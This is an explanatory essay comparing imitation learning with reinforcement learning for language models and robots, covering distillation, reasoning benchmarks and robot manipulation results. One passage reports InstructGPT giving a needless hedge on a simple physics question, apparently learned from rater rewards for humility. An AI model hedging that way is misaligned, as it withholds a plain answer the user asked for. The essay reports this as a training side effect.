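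The paper's title makes the failure sound more general than it was. Gudibande and colleagues also had ChatGPT generate 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training the 13-billion-parameter model to imitate these raised its score from 20 to 27, more than halfway to ChatGPT's. Imitation therefore worked for a narrow skill, even though it failed for ChatGPT's abilities as a whole. The researchers argue that ChatGPT had absorbed more from the web than the smaller models had, and that a set of conversations a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data couldn't make up the difference. But ChatGPT's own knowledge came largely from pretraining, which is imitation on a huge scale, so the failed attempt was to replace a large amount of imitation with a small amount.

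Imitative amplification could resemble either case, depending on what M has already learned. If the human answers a question about transit by combining facts M has already learned, M mainly has to learn how to combine them, and a modest number of demonstrations may be enough, as for LIMA. If the answers draw on broad knowledge that M lacks, the failed copies of ChatGPT are the closer comparison, and the developer would need to collect demonstrations on something like the scale of pretraining.

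### How much do developers now add to imitation?

In 2022, the stages after pretraining added little computation. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second). Training on demonstrations took 4.9, or 0.1% as much, and training InstructGPT took 60, or 1.6%.

Ord, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes 2018 to 2023 as the period when developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining, which grew about a millionfold between OpenAI's first GPT and GPT-4. Developers then turned to large amounts of RL. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the same base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from what it did after pretraining. This claim comes from outside analysts, however, and OpenAI's later training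 may have included new demonstrations as well as rewards.

Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing article, reports that the coding company Cursor disclosed using more computation for RL on its model Composer 1.5 than for pretraining the base model. Coding suits RL unusually well because a computer can check whether a program runs, so the balance may differ for general assistants. In Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026), the data supplier Scale AI reports that most of its work now concerns RL.

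RL could use most of the computation and still supply a small part of what the model knows, because it has to generate long attempts to obtain each small piece of feedback. The training stages have also become harder to tell apart. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each expert first copies demonstrations and then trains with rewards. A single model then learns from all the experts by coached copying. This final model gets its combined skills by imitation, but the experts it imitates needed rewards to become good enough to copy.

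In comparisons from 2025 and 2026, the benefit of adding rewards varied widely. RL after copying added almost nothing in Sagtani and Garg's fault-diagnosis task, but in Gu and colleagues' experiment on competition maths, RL helped a great deal and plain copying did harm. Both experiments used small models on narrow tasks, and neither repeated OpenAI's test of two versions of a large assistant on ordinary requests. The 73% from 2022 is therefore a poor guide to the margin today, when developers use far more RL and often reward correct results instead of answers that people like.

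### What imitation supplies and what it leaves weak

Language models learn fluency, translation and most factual knowledge by copying text. An OpenAI experiment shows this for translation. Training GPT-3 on human preferences to produce InstructGPT made it worse at translating French into English and at some reading tests. To limit the damage, OpenAI mixed next-token prediction back into the RL stage. This helped on every test where scores had fallen, but InstructGPT still translated less well than GPT-3.

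Pretraining also lets a model generalize from a few demonstrations. Over 96% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning prompts were in English, yet it could often follow instructions in other languages, and it could answer questions about code, which was rare in its fine-tuning data. LIMA could hold multi-turn conversations although none of its 1,000 fine-tuning examples contained one, and adding 30 such conversations made it much better at them. Style is the easiest thing to teach by imitation, as models trained to imitate ChatGPT show.

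Imitation is less effective at getting a model to give its best answer. A model pretrained on good, bad and careless explanations of inflation learns to produce all three, in roughly the proportions in which people write them. Demonstrations by careful writers improve the mix, but the model still learns to give answers typical of those writers. Rankings show which of the model's own answers people prefer, including when a contractor can recognise the better answer more easily than write it.

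Accuracy is another weak point, since a model that learns to copy people who knew the facts can learn to invent facts confidently. Long reasoning is also a weak point, because one wrong step can make the later steps wrong. Imitation works moderately well for teaching models to refuse harmful requests. Only 13 of LIMA's training examples involved such requests, and it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. It failed more often when the harmful intent was only implied.

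Training with rewards can introduce new faults. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately, and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and weight. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to hedge because they had told contractors to reward humility. A person writing a demonstration would probably have said that the pumpkin gets smashed.

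## Can mathematics and programming be learned by copying worked solutions?

Many strong small models learned to solve competition problems in mathematics and programming by copying worked solutions, even though one wrong step in a long solution can spoil all the later ones. Other AI models wrote most of these solutions, which include long passages of reasoning where the model tries an approach, checks it and sometimes gives it up.

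### Small models that copied a strong one

The Chinese company DeepSeek compared copying to RL in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 is a large model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek trained smaller open models to copy 800,000 samples of R1's output, without using any reward. It also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by RL for more than 10,000 steps, without showing it any of R1's solutions.

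The table gives the share of problems each model solved on a single attempt. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from a competition for strong school students, and LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | copying R1 | 28.9% | 16.9% |
| 7 billion | copying R1 | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| 14 billion | copying R1 | 69.7% | 53.1% |
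| 32 billion | copying R1 | 72.6% | 57.2% |
| 32 billion | RL | 47.0% | 40.2% |
| R1 | several stages | 79.8% | 65.9% |

At 32 billion parameters, the model trained by copying worked solutions scored about 26 points higher in mathematics and 17 points higher in programming than the model trained by reinforcement learning (RL). A 7-billion-parameter model trained by copying also scored higher than the 32-billion-parameter RL model in mathematics, but not in programming.

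DeepSeek had also tried RL on base models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. The models' answers got longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. This is roughly what we would expect from the bit count when a learner seldom finds a right answer. The comparison favors copying in one way, because it leaves out the resources needed to make R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

### How many solutions does a model need?

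A model can sometimes learn from as few as a thousand worked solutions. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers written by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 8 problems out of 30 to 15. The score rose to 17 when the researchers extended the model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to end.

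"s1: Simple test-time scaling" describes training a model on worked solutions to 1,000 questions chosen from a pool of 59,000. The selection excluded questions that either of two existing models could already answer, covered 50 subjects, and favoured questions that had needed long reasoning. Training on 1,000 random questions from the pool worked much worse, and training on the whole pool brought no substantial improvement over the chosen 1,000.

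Only 53.6% of the copied solutions were correct, so a student that improves by copying them is probably learning how to work through a problem more than particular results. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *OpenThoughts*, a much larger project. They tried many ways of removing bad answers from their training data, and none helped significantly.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on their final dataset of 1.2 million examples. It scored 69.0% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025, which they had not looked at while developing the dataset. It averaged 55.3% over twelve tests in mathematics, programming and science, while two models of the same size trained with RL averaged 52.9% and 51.6%.

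Small datasets had done little for a model of this size. An early version in the same project, trained on 17,000 examples, scored 14.3% on AIME 2024, about the same as the 15.0% the model scored before any such training. The version trained on 114,000 examples scored 29.3%, and the one trained on about a million scored 60.7%. The larger model in *s1* may have needed so few examples because it already had most of the skills and only had to learn to use them in longer solutions. This is a guess, because the two projects also used different teachers and questions.

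In imitative amplification, a person has to help write the answers that the model imitates, so the number of answers needed matters. People can write a thousand careful answers, but a million may be too many.

A stronger model can be a worse teacher. R1 scored higher than QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, on the tests Guha and colleagues used, but models trained on QwQ's solutions did better than those trained on R1's.

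### Copying a programmer at work

In competition programming, as in mathematics, the model writes one answer and a computer marks it. Practical programming takes many more steps, because the model has to read files, run commands and react to the results. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to copy 100,000 recordings of other models doing such work. Its score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real Python projects, rose from 29.1% to 54.0%.

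Two models that other developers had trained by RL from the same starting point scored 39.4% and 42.2%. The comparison gives copying an advantage, because the RL models had trained on only about 4,500 examples each. Raoof and colleagues also tried adding RL after copying in a smaller model, and the combination did better on average than their best model trained by copying alone.

When trained on 10,000 recordings from each source separately, the same small model scored anywhere from 0% to 32% on a sample of SWE-Bench problems, depending on where the tasks came from. Recordings in which the teacher took more turns also made better training data, possibly because they contain more mistakes and repairs. The student could then learn how to recover from mistakes, much as a robot learns to recover when its operator's runs include disturbances.

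### On-policy distillation, step by step

*On-policy distillation* is coached copying for language models, and it borrows its main idea from DAgger. Thinking Machines Lab describes a simple version:

1. The student writes its own solution to a problem.
2. The teacher reads that solution and computes, for each token, how likely it would have been to write the same token at that point. The teacher writes nothing itself, which makes this step cheap.
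3. The software subtracts the logarithm of the teacher's probability from the logarithm of the student's. The result is the token's penalty.
4. An RL algorithm makes tokens with a high penalty less likely and tokens with a negative penalty more likely.

Averaged over the student's attempts, the penalty is the *reverse KL divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1..t}) - \log \pi_T(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1..t})\bigr],$$

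where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ the teacher and $x_{1..t}$ the text so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 1%, the penalty is $\log_2 50$, or 5.6 bits. If both gave it 50%, the penalty is zero.

Ordinary copying uses the forward divergence, which penalizes the student model for failing to predict anything the teacher model writes. The reverse divergence penalizes the student only for writing things the teacher wouldn't, so a small student can learn one of the teacher's methods and ignore the rest. But the teacher's feedback can't reinforce a step the student never writes, so developers usually start with ordinary copying.

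Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the penalties with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalised the words that began the wrong approach, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

### What it costs

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares this method with RL on an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to copy fixed solutions. GPQA Diamond is a set of advanced science questions, and a GPU hour is one AI processor running for one hour.

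| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying fixed solutions | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

In Qwen's experiment, on-policy distillation did better than RL with a tenth of the processor time. Thinking Machines Lab tried to replicate this result, and on-policy distillation raised a model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. The lab estimates that Qwen's RL run used about as much compute as copying 2 million fixed solutions would have.

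The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher. Qwen used its largest models as teachers, and RL had raised the largest one's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1% to 85.1%. A developer that makes a family of models can use the same teacher for many students, so it doesn't have to repeat that training for each one. Qwen later used the same two steps, fixed solutions and then coaching, for the small models in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

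### When coaching fails

A stronger teacher doesn't always help. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried two teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. One was the same model after further reinforcement learning. The other was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter version, also trained to imitate R1, which scored slightly higher than the first teacher. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to the first teacher but learned nothing from the larger one.

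Li and colleagues' explanation is that the larger model scored better because it had more capacity, but it had learned from the same solutions as the student, so its solutions gave the student little new to learn from.

With the roles swapped, the small RL-trained model became the student and its earlier version became the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from RL. The 7-billion-parameter teacher lowered the student's score to about the same level, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student had before coaching. Coaching evidently transfers the teacher's way of working, whether or not it suits the student better than its own.

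Long solutions also cause trouble. Li and colleagues had a teacher take over partly written solutions from its student. This raised the success rate by 37 percentage points when the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 points after 16,000. By then the student's text was probably so unlike anything the teacher would write that the teacher's advice helped little. Training worked best when they capped answers at 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and became unstable at 10,000 and 15,000. DAgger's guarantee assumes an expert who knows what to do wherever the learner ends up, which may not be true of a language model.

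*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports another collapse. On logic puzzles, ordinary on-policy distillation improved a small student at first but failed midway through training, and the student never matched its teacher. The paper's variant avoided this. It also raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 10% to over 41% on AIME 2024 within 150 updates, while RL reached only about 25% in the same number of updates.

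The teacher's signal seems to be most useful on the student's failed attempts. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues) estimated which change to the student would most increase its chance of success, and compared this with the change the teacher's signal would produce. The two changes agreed much better on failed attempts than on successful ones, where the signal tended to be noisy. The paper found no single set-up that was best for every student and task.

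### Where did the teacher's skill come from?

All these students learned by imitation, but most of their teachers had trained with rewards. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that matters, using a fixed set of problems with checkable answers. The researchers either trained a small student on the problems directly by RL, or trained a larger teacher on them by RL and had the student copy the teacher. As a control, they had the student copy the same teacher as it was before RL.

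| How the student learned | Mathematics, 1.7B Qwen student | Mathematics, 8B Llama student | Programming, 7B Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher before RL | 71.5% | 55.4% | 87.5% |
| Its own RL | 75.9% | 59.8% | 87.9% |
| Copying the teacher after RL | 79.3% | 62.1% | 91.2% |

Copying beat RL only when the teacher had been through RL first. Even with a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher, the student learned less from copying the teacher's pre-RL version than from doing RL itself. In programming, the difference between the first two rows is smaller than the margin of error, so copying a teacher without RL training worked about as well as direct RL.

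Coaching accounted for much of the advantage. When the smallest student only copied fixed solutions from the RL-trained teacher, it scored 76.0%, no better than with its own RL. RL also helped the student more after it had copied the teacher. In one version of the experiment, the student first trained on only half the problems. RL on the other half then raised its score from 75.4% to 78.5%, while the same amount of RL on the first half made almost no difference.

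Sang and colleagues held the number of problems fixed but not the amount of computation, and RL on a large teacher takes a lot of computation. Their "untrained" teachers were released models, whose developers may already have used some RL. The experiment is still good evidence that imitation passed on a skill that RL had produced. A developer who wanted to avoid RL altogether couldn't count on reaching the scores in the bottom row, or on having a model like R1 to copy.

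### Does RL add ability, or make existing ability reliable?

Imitation would deserve more of the credit if RL only brings out what a model had already learned by copying text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this is mostly what RL does at present. They count a problem as solved if the model gets it right at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is

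$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. It scores 2% with one attempt per problem and 99.4% with 256. If RL then raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, the model scores 45% with one attempt and 50% with 256. RL has made the model far more useful, but the model can now solve only one of the two problems.

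Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and questions about images, models trained by RL did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, with 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before RL than after.

A model that makes many attempts at a numerical answer will sometimes hit it by accident. To check whether luck explained the correct answers, the researchers read the original model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

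Student models that copied a stronger teacher solved problems they had previously failed on every attempt. In Qwen's experiment, too, on-policy distillation raised both the score on single attempts and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning raised only the single-attempt score.

A model that succeeds once in 50 attempts arguably doesn't have much of an ability, because someone who needs the answer to a new problem can't tell which of 256 attempts is right without a way to check them. Yue and colleagues also tested only particular models with limited RL, and they think longer training and tasks with more interaction might produce new skills.

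DeepSeek draws a more optimistic conclusion from R1-Zero, a version of R1 that went straight from pretraining to RL. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and in the correct format. During RL, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to check its work and change approach. But the pretraining text may have contained this kind of reasoning, and Yue and colleagues found that models sometimes produced it before RL.

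DeepSeek partly addressed this worry by repeating the experiment with an older 7-billion-parameter model. That model was released before the first reasoning models, so its training text couldn't have included their outputs. After RL it scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the version its makers had trained in the ordinary way. RL can therefore improve reasoning without any reasoning model to copy from. The result doesn't show whether the older model could have found the same solutions before RL, given enough attempts.

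These findings conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues say RL gives teachers new capabilities, while Yue and colleagues say it does not. Training that raises a teacher's chance of producing a good solution from 2% to 90% adds no new capability by Yue and colleagues' measure, but a student can still learn a lot from that teacher's solutions.

### What happens when the rules change

Copied skills may also be brittle. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a card game where the player must make 24 from the numbers on four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training. The researchers then tested the model with these cards counting as 11, 12 and 13, and gave it the new values in the instructions. In a second task, the model trained to find its way through a city using compass directions and then had to use "left" and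 "right".

| Task under new rules | Starting model | After more copying | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

A model could fall from 80.8% to 1.3% just by having learned to answer every question with a compass direction, since none of its demonstrations contained any other kind of answer. But the models trained with RL also practiced on only one set of rules, and they improved under the new ones, so the narrow training data can't be the whole explanation. RL needed some imitation first, because the copying stage taught the model to give answers in a format the reward program could read.

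Copying can teach more than memorised answers, and the experiment doesn't show otherwise. Student models trained on Guha and colleagues' dataset did well on competitions that weren't used to develop it, and training on the 1,000 solutions in *s1* also raised a student's science score from 49.0% to 56.6%. Those tests had new problems but familiar rules. Chu and colleagues changed what counted as a correct answer, which is harder for a model whose demonstrations all used the same rule.

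More varied or better chosen demonstrations might narrow the gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalises better in models that handle images and text, and tries to bring copying closer to RL by filtering the training data. If filtering works, the gap is at least partly due to the demonstrations rather than to imitation itself.

### Problems with no solution to copy

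A model can learn useful methods from worked solutions, but an unsolved problem has none to copy, so the model has to find the solution itself. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without demonstrations partly because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

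RL needs some way to recognise success, and R1-Zero's reward relied on problems whose answers were already known. For an open problem in mathematics, a program that checks every step of a proof could replace the known answer, but there is no such program for checking a research plan or a transit design.

Imitative amplification has no reward, so its new solutions have to come from the human and M working together. If Yue and colleagues are right about what RL mostly does, the human might be able to do some of it instead. In the example with a 2% success rate, a human who asked M for 256 solutions would almost always get at least one correct one. The human would still have to recognise it, and M could then learn to produce such solutions on the first try by copying the human's choice.

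## Can robots learn fine motor control from demonstrations alone?

Hubinger used fine motor control as an example of a skill that imitation would not teach competitively. Robots trained only on recordings of people have since put batteries into remote controls, hung up shirts and tied shoelaces. But they are slow and fail much more often than people do. When researchers added a reward, the robots became faster and more reliable.

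### Recording a demonstration

Video doesn't contain motor commands, so researchers usually collect demonstrations by *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot's arms through the task. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes ALOHA, a two-armed system that costs less than $20,000. The operator moves a pair of small "leader" arms by hand, and a pair of larger "follower" arms matches their joint angles. A computer records the arms' positions and the images from four cameras fifty times a second.

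The policy should copy the leader's positions rather than the follower's, because the difference between them determines how hard the robot pushes. For example, if the follower's gripper is pressing on a battery that won't go in and the operator keeps moving the leader down, the follower's motors push harder to catch up. A policy that copied the follower's positions would learn where to put the gripper but not how hard to press.

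The policy receives the camera images and the follower's joint positions. For each time step it outputs 14 numbers, the target positions for six joints and a gripper on each arm. A fast controller in the motors moves the arms to these targets. The arms can miss a target by 5 to 8 millimetres, and some tasks fail if the error is a few millimetres, so the policy has to keep correcting the arms using the camera images.

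### From batteries to shoelaces

Zhao and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of six tasks, using 50 demonstrations per task, or 100 for threading a Velcro tie. Each task's demonstrations contained only 10 to 20 minutes of recorded movement. In 25 trials of each task, the robot succeeded 96% of the time at inserting a battery, 92% at putting a shoe on a mannequin's foot, 88% at opening a zip-lock bag and 84% at taking the lid off a small sauce cup. It succeeded 64% of the time at hanging a strip of tape on a box and only 20% at threading the tie.

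Four earlier imitation methods never completed the battery or the bag task. Much of the improvement came from action chunking, which limits compounding error. In simulated tasks, predicting commands in chunks of 100 instead of one at a time raised average success from 1% to 44%. The Velcro tie remained hard partly because it was black and lay on a black table, so it was barely visible in the camera images.

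Demonstrations are also harder to imitate when people do the same task in different ways. An operator may go around a block to the left or to the right before pushing it, and a policy that averages these paths runs straight into the block. The method in *Diffusion Policy* (2023) starts from random noise, so it can pick one side and stick to it. It pushed a T-shaped block into place in 95% of trials and turned a mug upside down in 90%. Using two arms, it unrolled a mat in 75% of trials after 162 demonstrations, folded a shirt in 75% after 284, and used a hand-cranked egg beater in 55% after 210.

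When a researcher moved the block during a trial, the robot went around and pushed from the other side, although no demonstration contained such a correction. But when the robot failed to grasp the edge of the mat, it sometimes kept repeating the same movement. Robots trained by imitation can evidently recover from some mistakes that don't appear in their demonstrations, but not reliably.

Zhao, Tompson and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHA Unleashed*, tested how far the same approach would go with much more data. Over eight months, 35 operators recorded more than 26,000 demonstrations of five tasks on ten robots. The team trained one diffusion policy per task and tried each version of a task 20 times:

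| Task | Demonstrations | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging up a shirt, laid flat | 8,658 for both versions | 75% |
| Hanging up a shirt, crumpled | | 70% |
| Tying a shoelace, laces laid out | 5,133 for both versions | 70% |
| Tying a shoelace, laces tangled or shoe turned | | 40% |
| Replacing a robot's finger | 5,247 | 75% |
| Fitting three gears onto a socket | 4,005 | 40% |
| Stacking a bowl, a cup and a fork | 3,198 | 25% |

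With only 20 trials, each figure could easily be off by 15 or 20 percentage points. Still, the robot learned to do all this without a reward, and the team believed it was the first to tie shoelaces with a single learned policy. On the gear task, success fell with each additional gear. The robot fitted at least one gear in 95% of trials, at least two in 75%, and all three in 40%.

### More recordings, or more kitchens?

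Halving the number of shirt demonstrations hardly affected the robot's success with a flat shirt, but its success with a crumpled one fell from 70% to 20%. With a quarter of the demonstrations, it succeeded 30% of the time with the flat shirt and never with the crumpled one. A shirt can be crumpled in many more ways than it can lie flat, so the robot needs more demonstrations to learn to handle a crumpled one.

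The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. From that quarter of the data, the team kept only the shorter half of the recordings, because operators who finished quickly had usually made fewer mistakes. Success with the flat shirt rose from 30% to 55%. Keeping only the shortest quarter of the recordings gave 40%, probably because too few were left.

These policies worked in the rooms where operators had trained them. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) asks what it takes to work in a new room with a new object. The researchers recorded over 40,000 demonstrations using a hand-held gripper, which a person can carry from place to place without a robot. They then tested policies in more than 15,000 robot trials. Testers scored each step of a task, and the scores add up to a number $S$ between 0 and 1. The shortfall roughly followed a power law,

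$$1 - S \approx \beta N^{-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of different places in the training data, each with its own object, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. The number of demonstrations followed no such law. With 32 places, results stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per place.

Robots can get quite good results from demonstrations alone. Trained policies succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials at pouring water, placing a computer mouse, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, all in places that were not in the training data. Four people collected the data for the towel and charger tasks in one afternoon.

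Getting from good to excellent requires training in many more places. The policy for placing a mouse scored 0.93 after training in 32 places, and the researchers predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191. Cutting the shortfall from a perfect score to about one-seventh would take 37 times as many places, or nearly four times as many for each halving. They didn't test this prediction, which extrapolates far beyond their data.

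Robots can also learn more from each recording if they first train on many other tasks. The Toyota Research Institute studied this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), using 1,700 hours of demonstrations. In 1,800 real trials, the people running the robot didn't know which policy was in control. Policies with this training needed fewer demonstrations of a new task than policies trained on that task alone.

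Broadly trained policies also performed better under unfamiliar conditions. After further training on each task, the broadly trained policy clearly beat the single-task policy on 3 of 16 simulated tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed conditions. Without that further training, it was usually no better than the single-task policy. The institute chose tasks hard enough for success rates near 50%, so its results are better evidence of which method works best than of how often robots succeed.

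*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success on real robots kept rising as training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. A *vision-language-action (VLA) model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. Developers usually build one from a model already trained on images and text from the web, so it doesn't need to learn to recognize everyday objects, such as cups, from the robot recordings.

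### What a reward adds

None of these experiments shows how well a robot could do by learning from a reward. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) directly compares imitation with reinforcement learning. Its system, HIL-SERL, starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task. The robot then practises while a person watches and takes over when it gets into trouble. A small network trained to recognise success from camera images gives a reward of one when the task is done and zero otherwise.

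For most tasks, the imitator in the comparison also got corrections. It made the same number of attempts, and a person took over about as often, but it only learned to copy what the person did. This is a form of coached copying, so the comparison is fairer to imitation than a test against fixed recordings would be. The team ran each policy 100 times per task:

| Task | Success, imitation | Success, RL | Time, imitation | Time, RL |
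|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Average over all tasks | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

Most of the RL policies took between one and two and a half hours to train on the robot, and the timing belt policy took six. A run of 100 successes is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, but the gap between RL and imitation is far too large to be due to chance.

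More recordings would not necessarily have closed the gap. In the pan task, the imitator succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200. That task was an exception to the equal treatment because a person can't usefully take over in the middle of a flip, so the imitator learned from recordings alone.

RL also depended on human help. Without demonstrations or corrections, it scored 0% on all three tasks where the team tried it. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot always flipped the object, but it inserted the memory card only 48% of the time and never fit a car dashboard panel. RL reinforces successful attempts, and a robot that never succeeds has none to reinforce. Small language models that seldom find a right answer have a similar problem.

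Luo and colleagues explain the difference by examining the gripper's paths as the robot learned to insert the memory card. During RL, the paths gradually formed a funnel, wide at the start and narrow at the slot, as the robot practised recovering from many slightly wrong positions. The imitator's paths stayed more spread out. With a reward, the robot can try several ways out of a bad position and keep the one that works, while a correction shows it only one.

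The gain in speed comes from *discounting*, which makes a reward worth less the later it arrives. If a reward of 1 shrinks by 1% per step, finishing in 54 steps is worth 0.58 and finishing in 96 steps is worth 0.38, whereas imitation training doesn't reward speed.

These tests were narrow. Each had one task in one workspace, and a picture could show whether the robot had finished. Physical Intelligence's robot had to do longer and more varied jobs. The company gave it a penalty of one for every step and a large penalty for failing, so the total score reflected both speed and success. A second network learned to predict from the camera images how many steps remained. If it predicts 1,000 steps and then predicts 900 after the robot has taken 50, the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction.

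The company labeled actions "Advantage: positive" if they did sufficiently better than predicted and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy then trained by ordinary copying on all the data, including failed attempts, with the labels as part of its input. When the robot was in use, the company always set the label to "positive". So even here the policy learned by copying, but a reward determined which actions it would repeat.

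After practice, the robot completed more than twice as many successful jobs per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and failures fell by about half. Success exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone, because the earlier policy wasn't trained by imitation alone (its pretraining had used the same labels) and the final policy also had extra data from practice.

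Two smaller tests come closer to doing that, because the robot practised without human corrections. In one, the robot had copied demonstrations and already folded T-shirts and shorts nearly as reliably as it could, but two rounds of practice raised the number it folded per hour by 50%. In the other, the robot often left a shirt's collar facing down at first. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

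### Where would enough data come from?

In 2025 the roboticist Ken Goldberg described a "100,000-year data gap" between language and robotics. A person would need roughly that long to read all the text that trains a large language model, while 20,000 hours of robot data is a little over two years. The comparison is loose, because an hour of video and motor commands contains far more raw data than an hour of reading. But at ALOHA's rate of 50 commands a second, 20,000 hours is only 3.6 billion time steps, most of them nearly identical to the ones before, while large language models train on trillions of tokens.

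The gap matters less for a single skill, since an afternoon of recordings can teach a robot to fold towels in new rooms. It matters more for a robot meant to do whatever someone asks in any home, the way a language model can answer questions on almost any subject.

Goldberg proposed using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, so that they collect data as they work. *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), from the start-up Dream Labs, calls collecting this data a chicken-and-egg problem. Cars were useful before they could drive themselves, so millions of drivers produced data for free, but hardly anyone buys a robot arm that can't do anything yet. The company says its model can control two-armed robots that were not in its training data, which would let a new robot start work without demonstrations recorded on that robot.

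Others hope to train robots on videos of people, which are plentiful. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model trained first on 50,000 hours of first-person video labelled with hand movements, and then on robot data. On a simulated benchmark, it succeeded 92% of the time in tidy scenes like those it had trained on, and 69% when the scenes varied at random. Runway's *Praxis-1* similarly turns a model trained on video into one that controls robots. Both approaches still need a way to translate what the video shows into commands for a robot's motors.

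Video also leaves out force and touch, which can matter a lot. In an experiment with the egg beater, an expert operator who steered the robot without any sense of force failed in all ten attempts, often by pulling the crank off the beater. The same person succeeded in all ten attempts with controls that pushed back against the operator's hands. Some developers now record touch directly. Le Fil Robotique's *Ant Group : Robbyant publie en open source LingBot-Touch* (2026) reports on a model for robot hands trained on nearly 5,000 hours of touch data from several kinds of sensor.

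By late 2026, the larger systems combined several of these sources. Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a model trained on 147 million image-text examples and 15,060 hours of recordings from 12 types of robot. In the last stage of training, people corrected the model on real robots, and it learned to copy the corrections and avoid the actions that preceded them. *ScaleVLA* (2026) scales this kind of model to 552 billion parameters, around a hundred times as many as Physical Intelligence's model.

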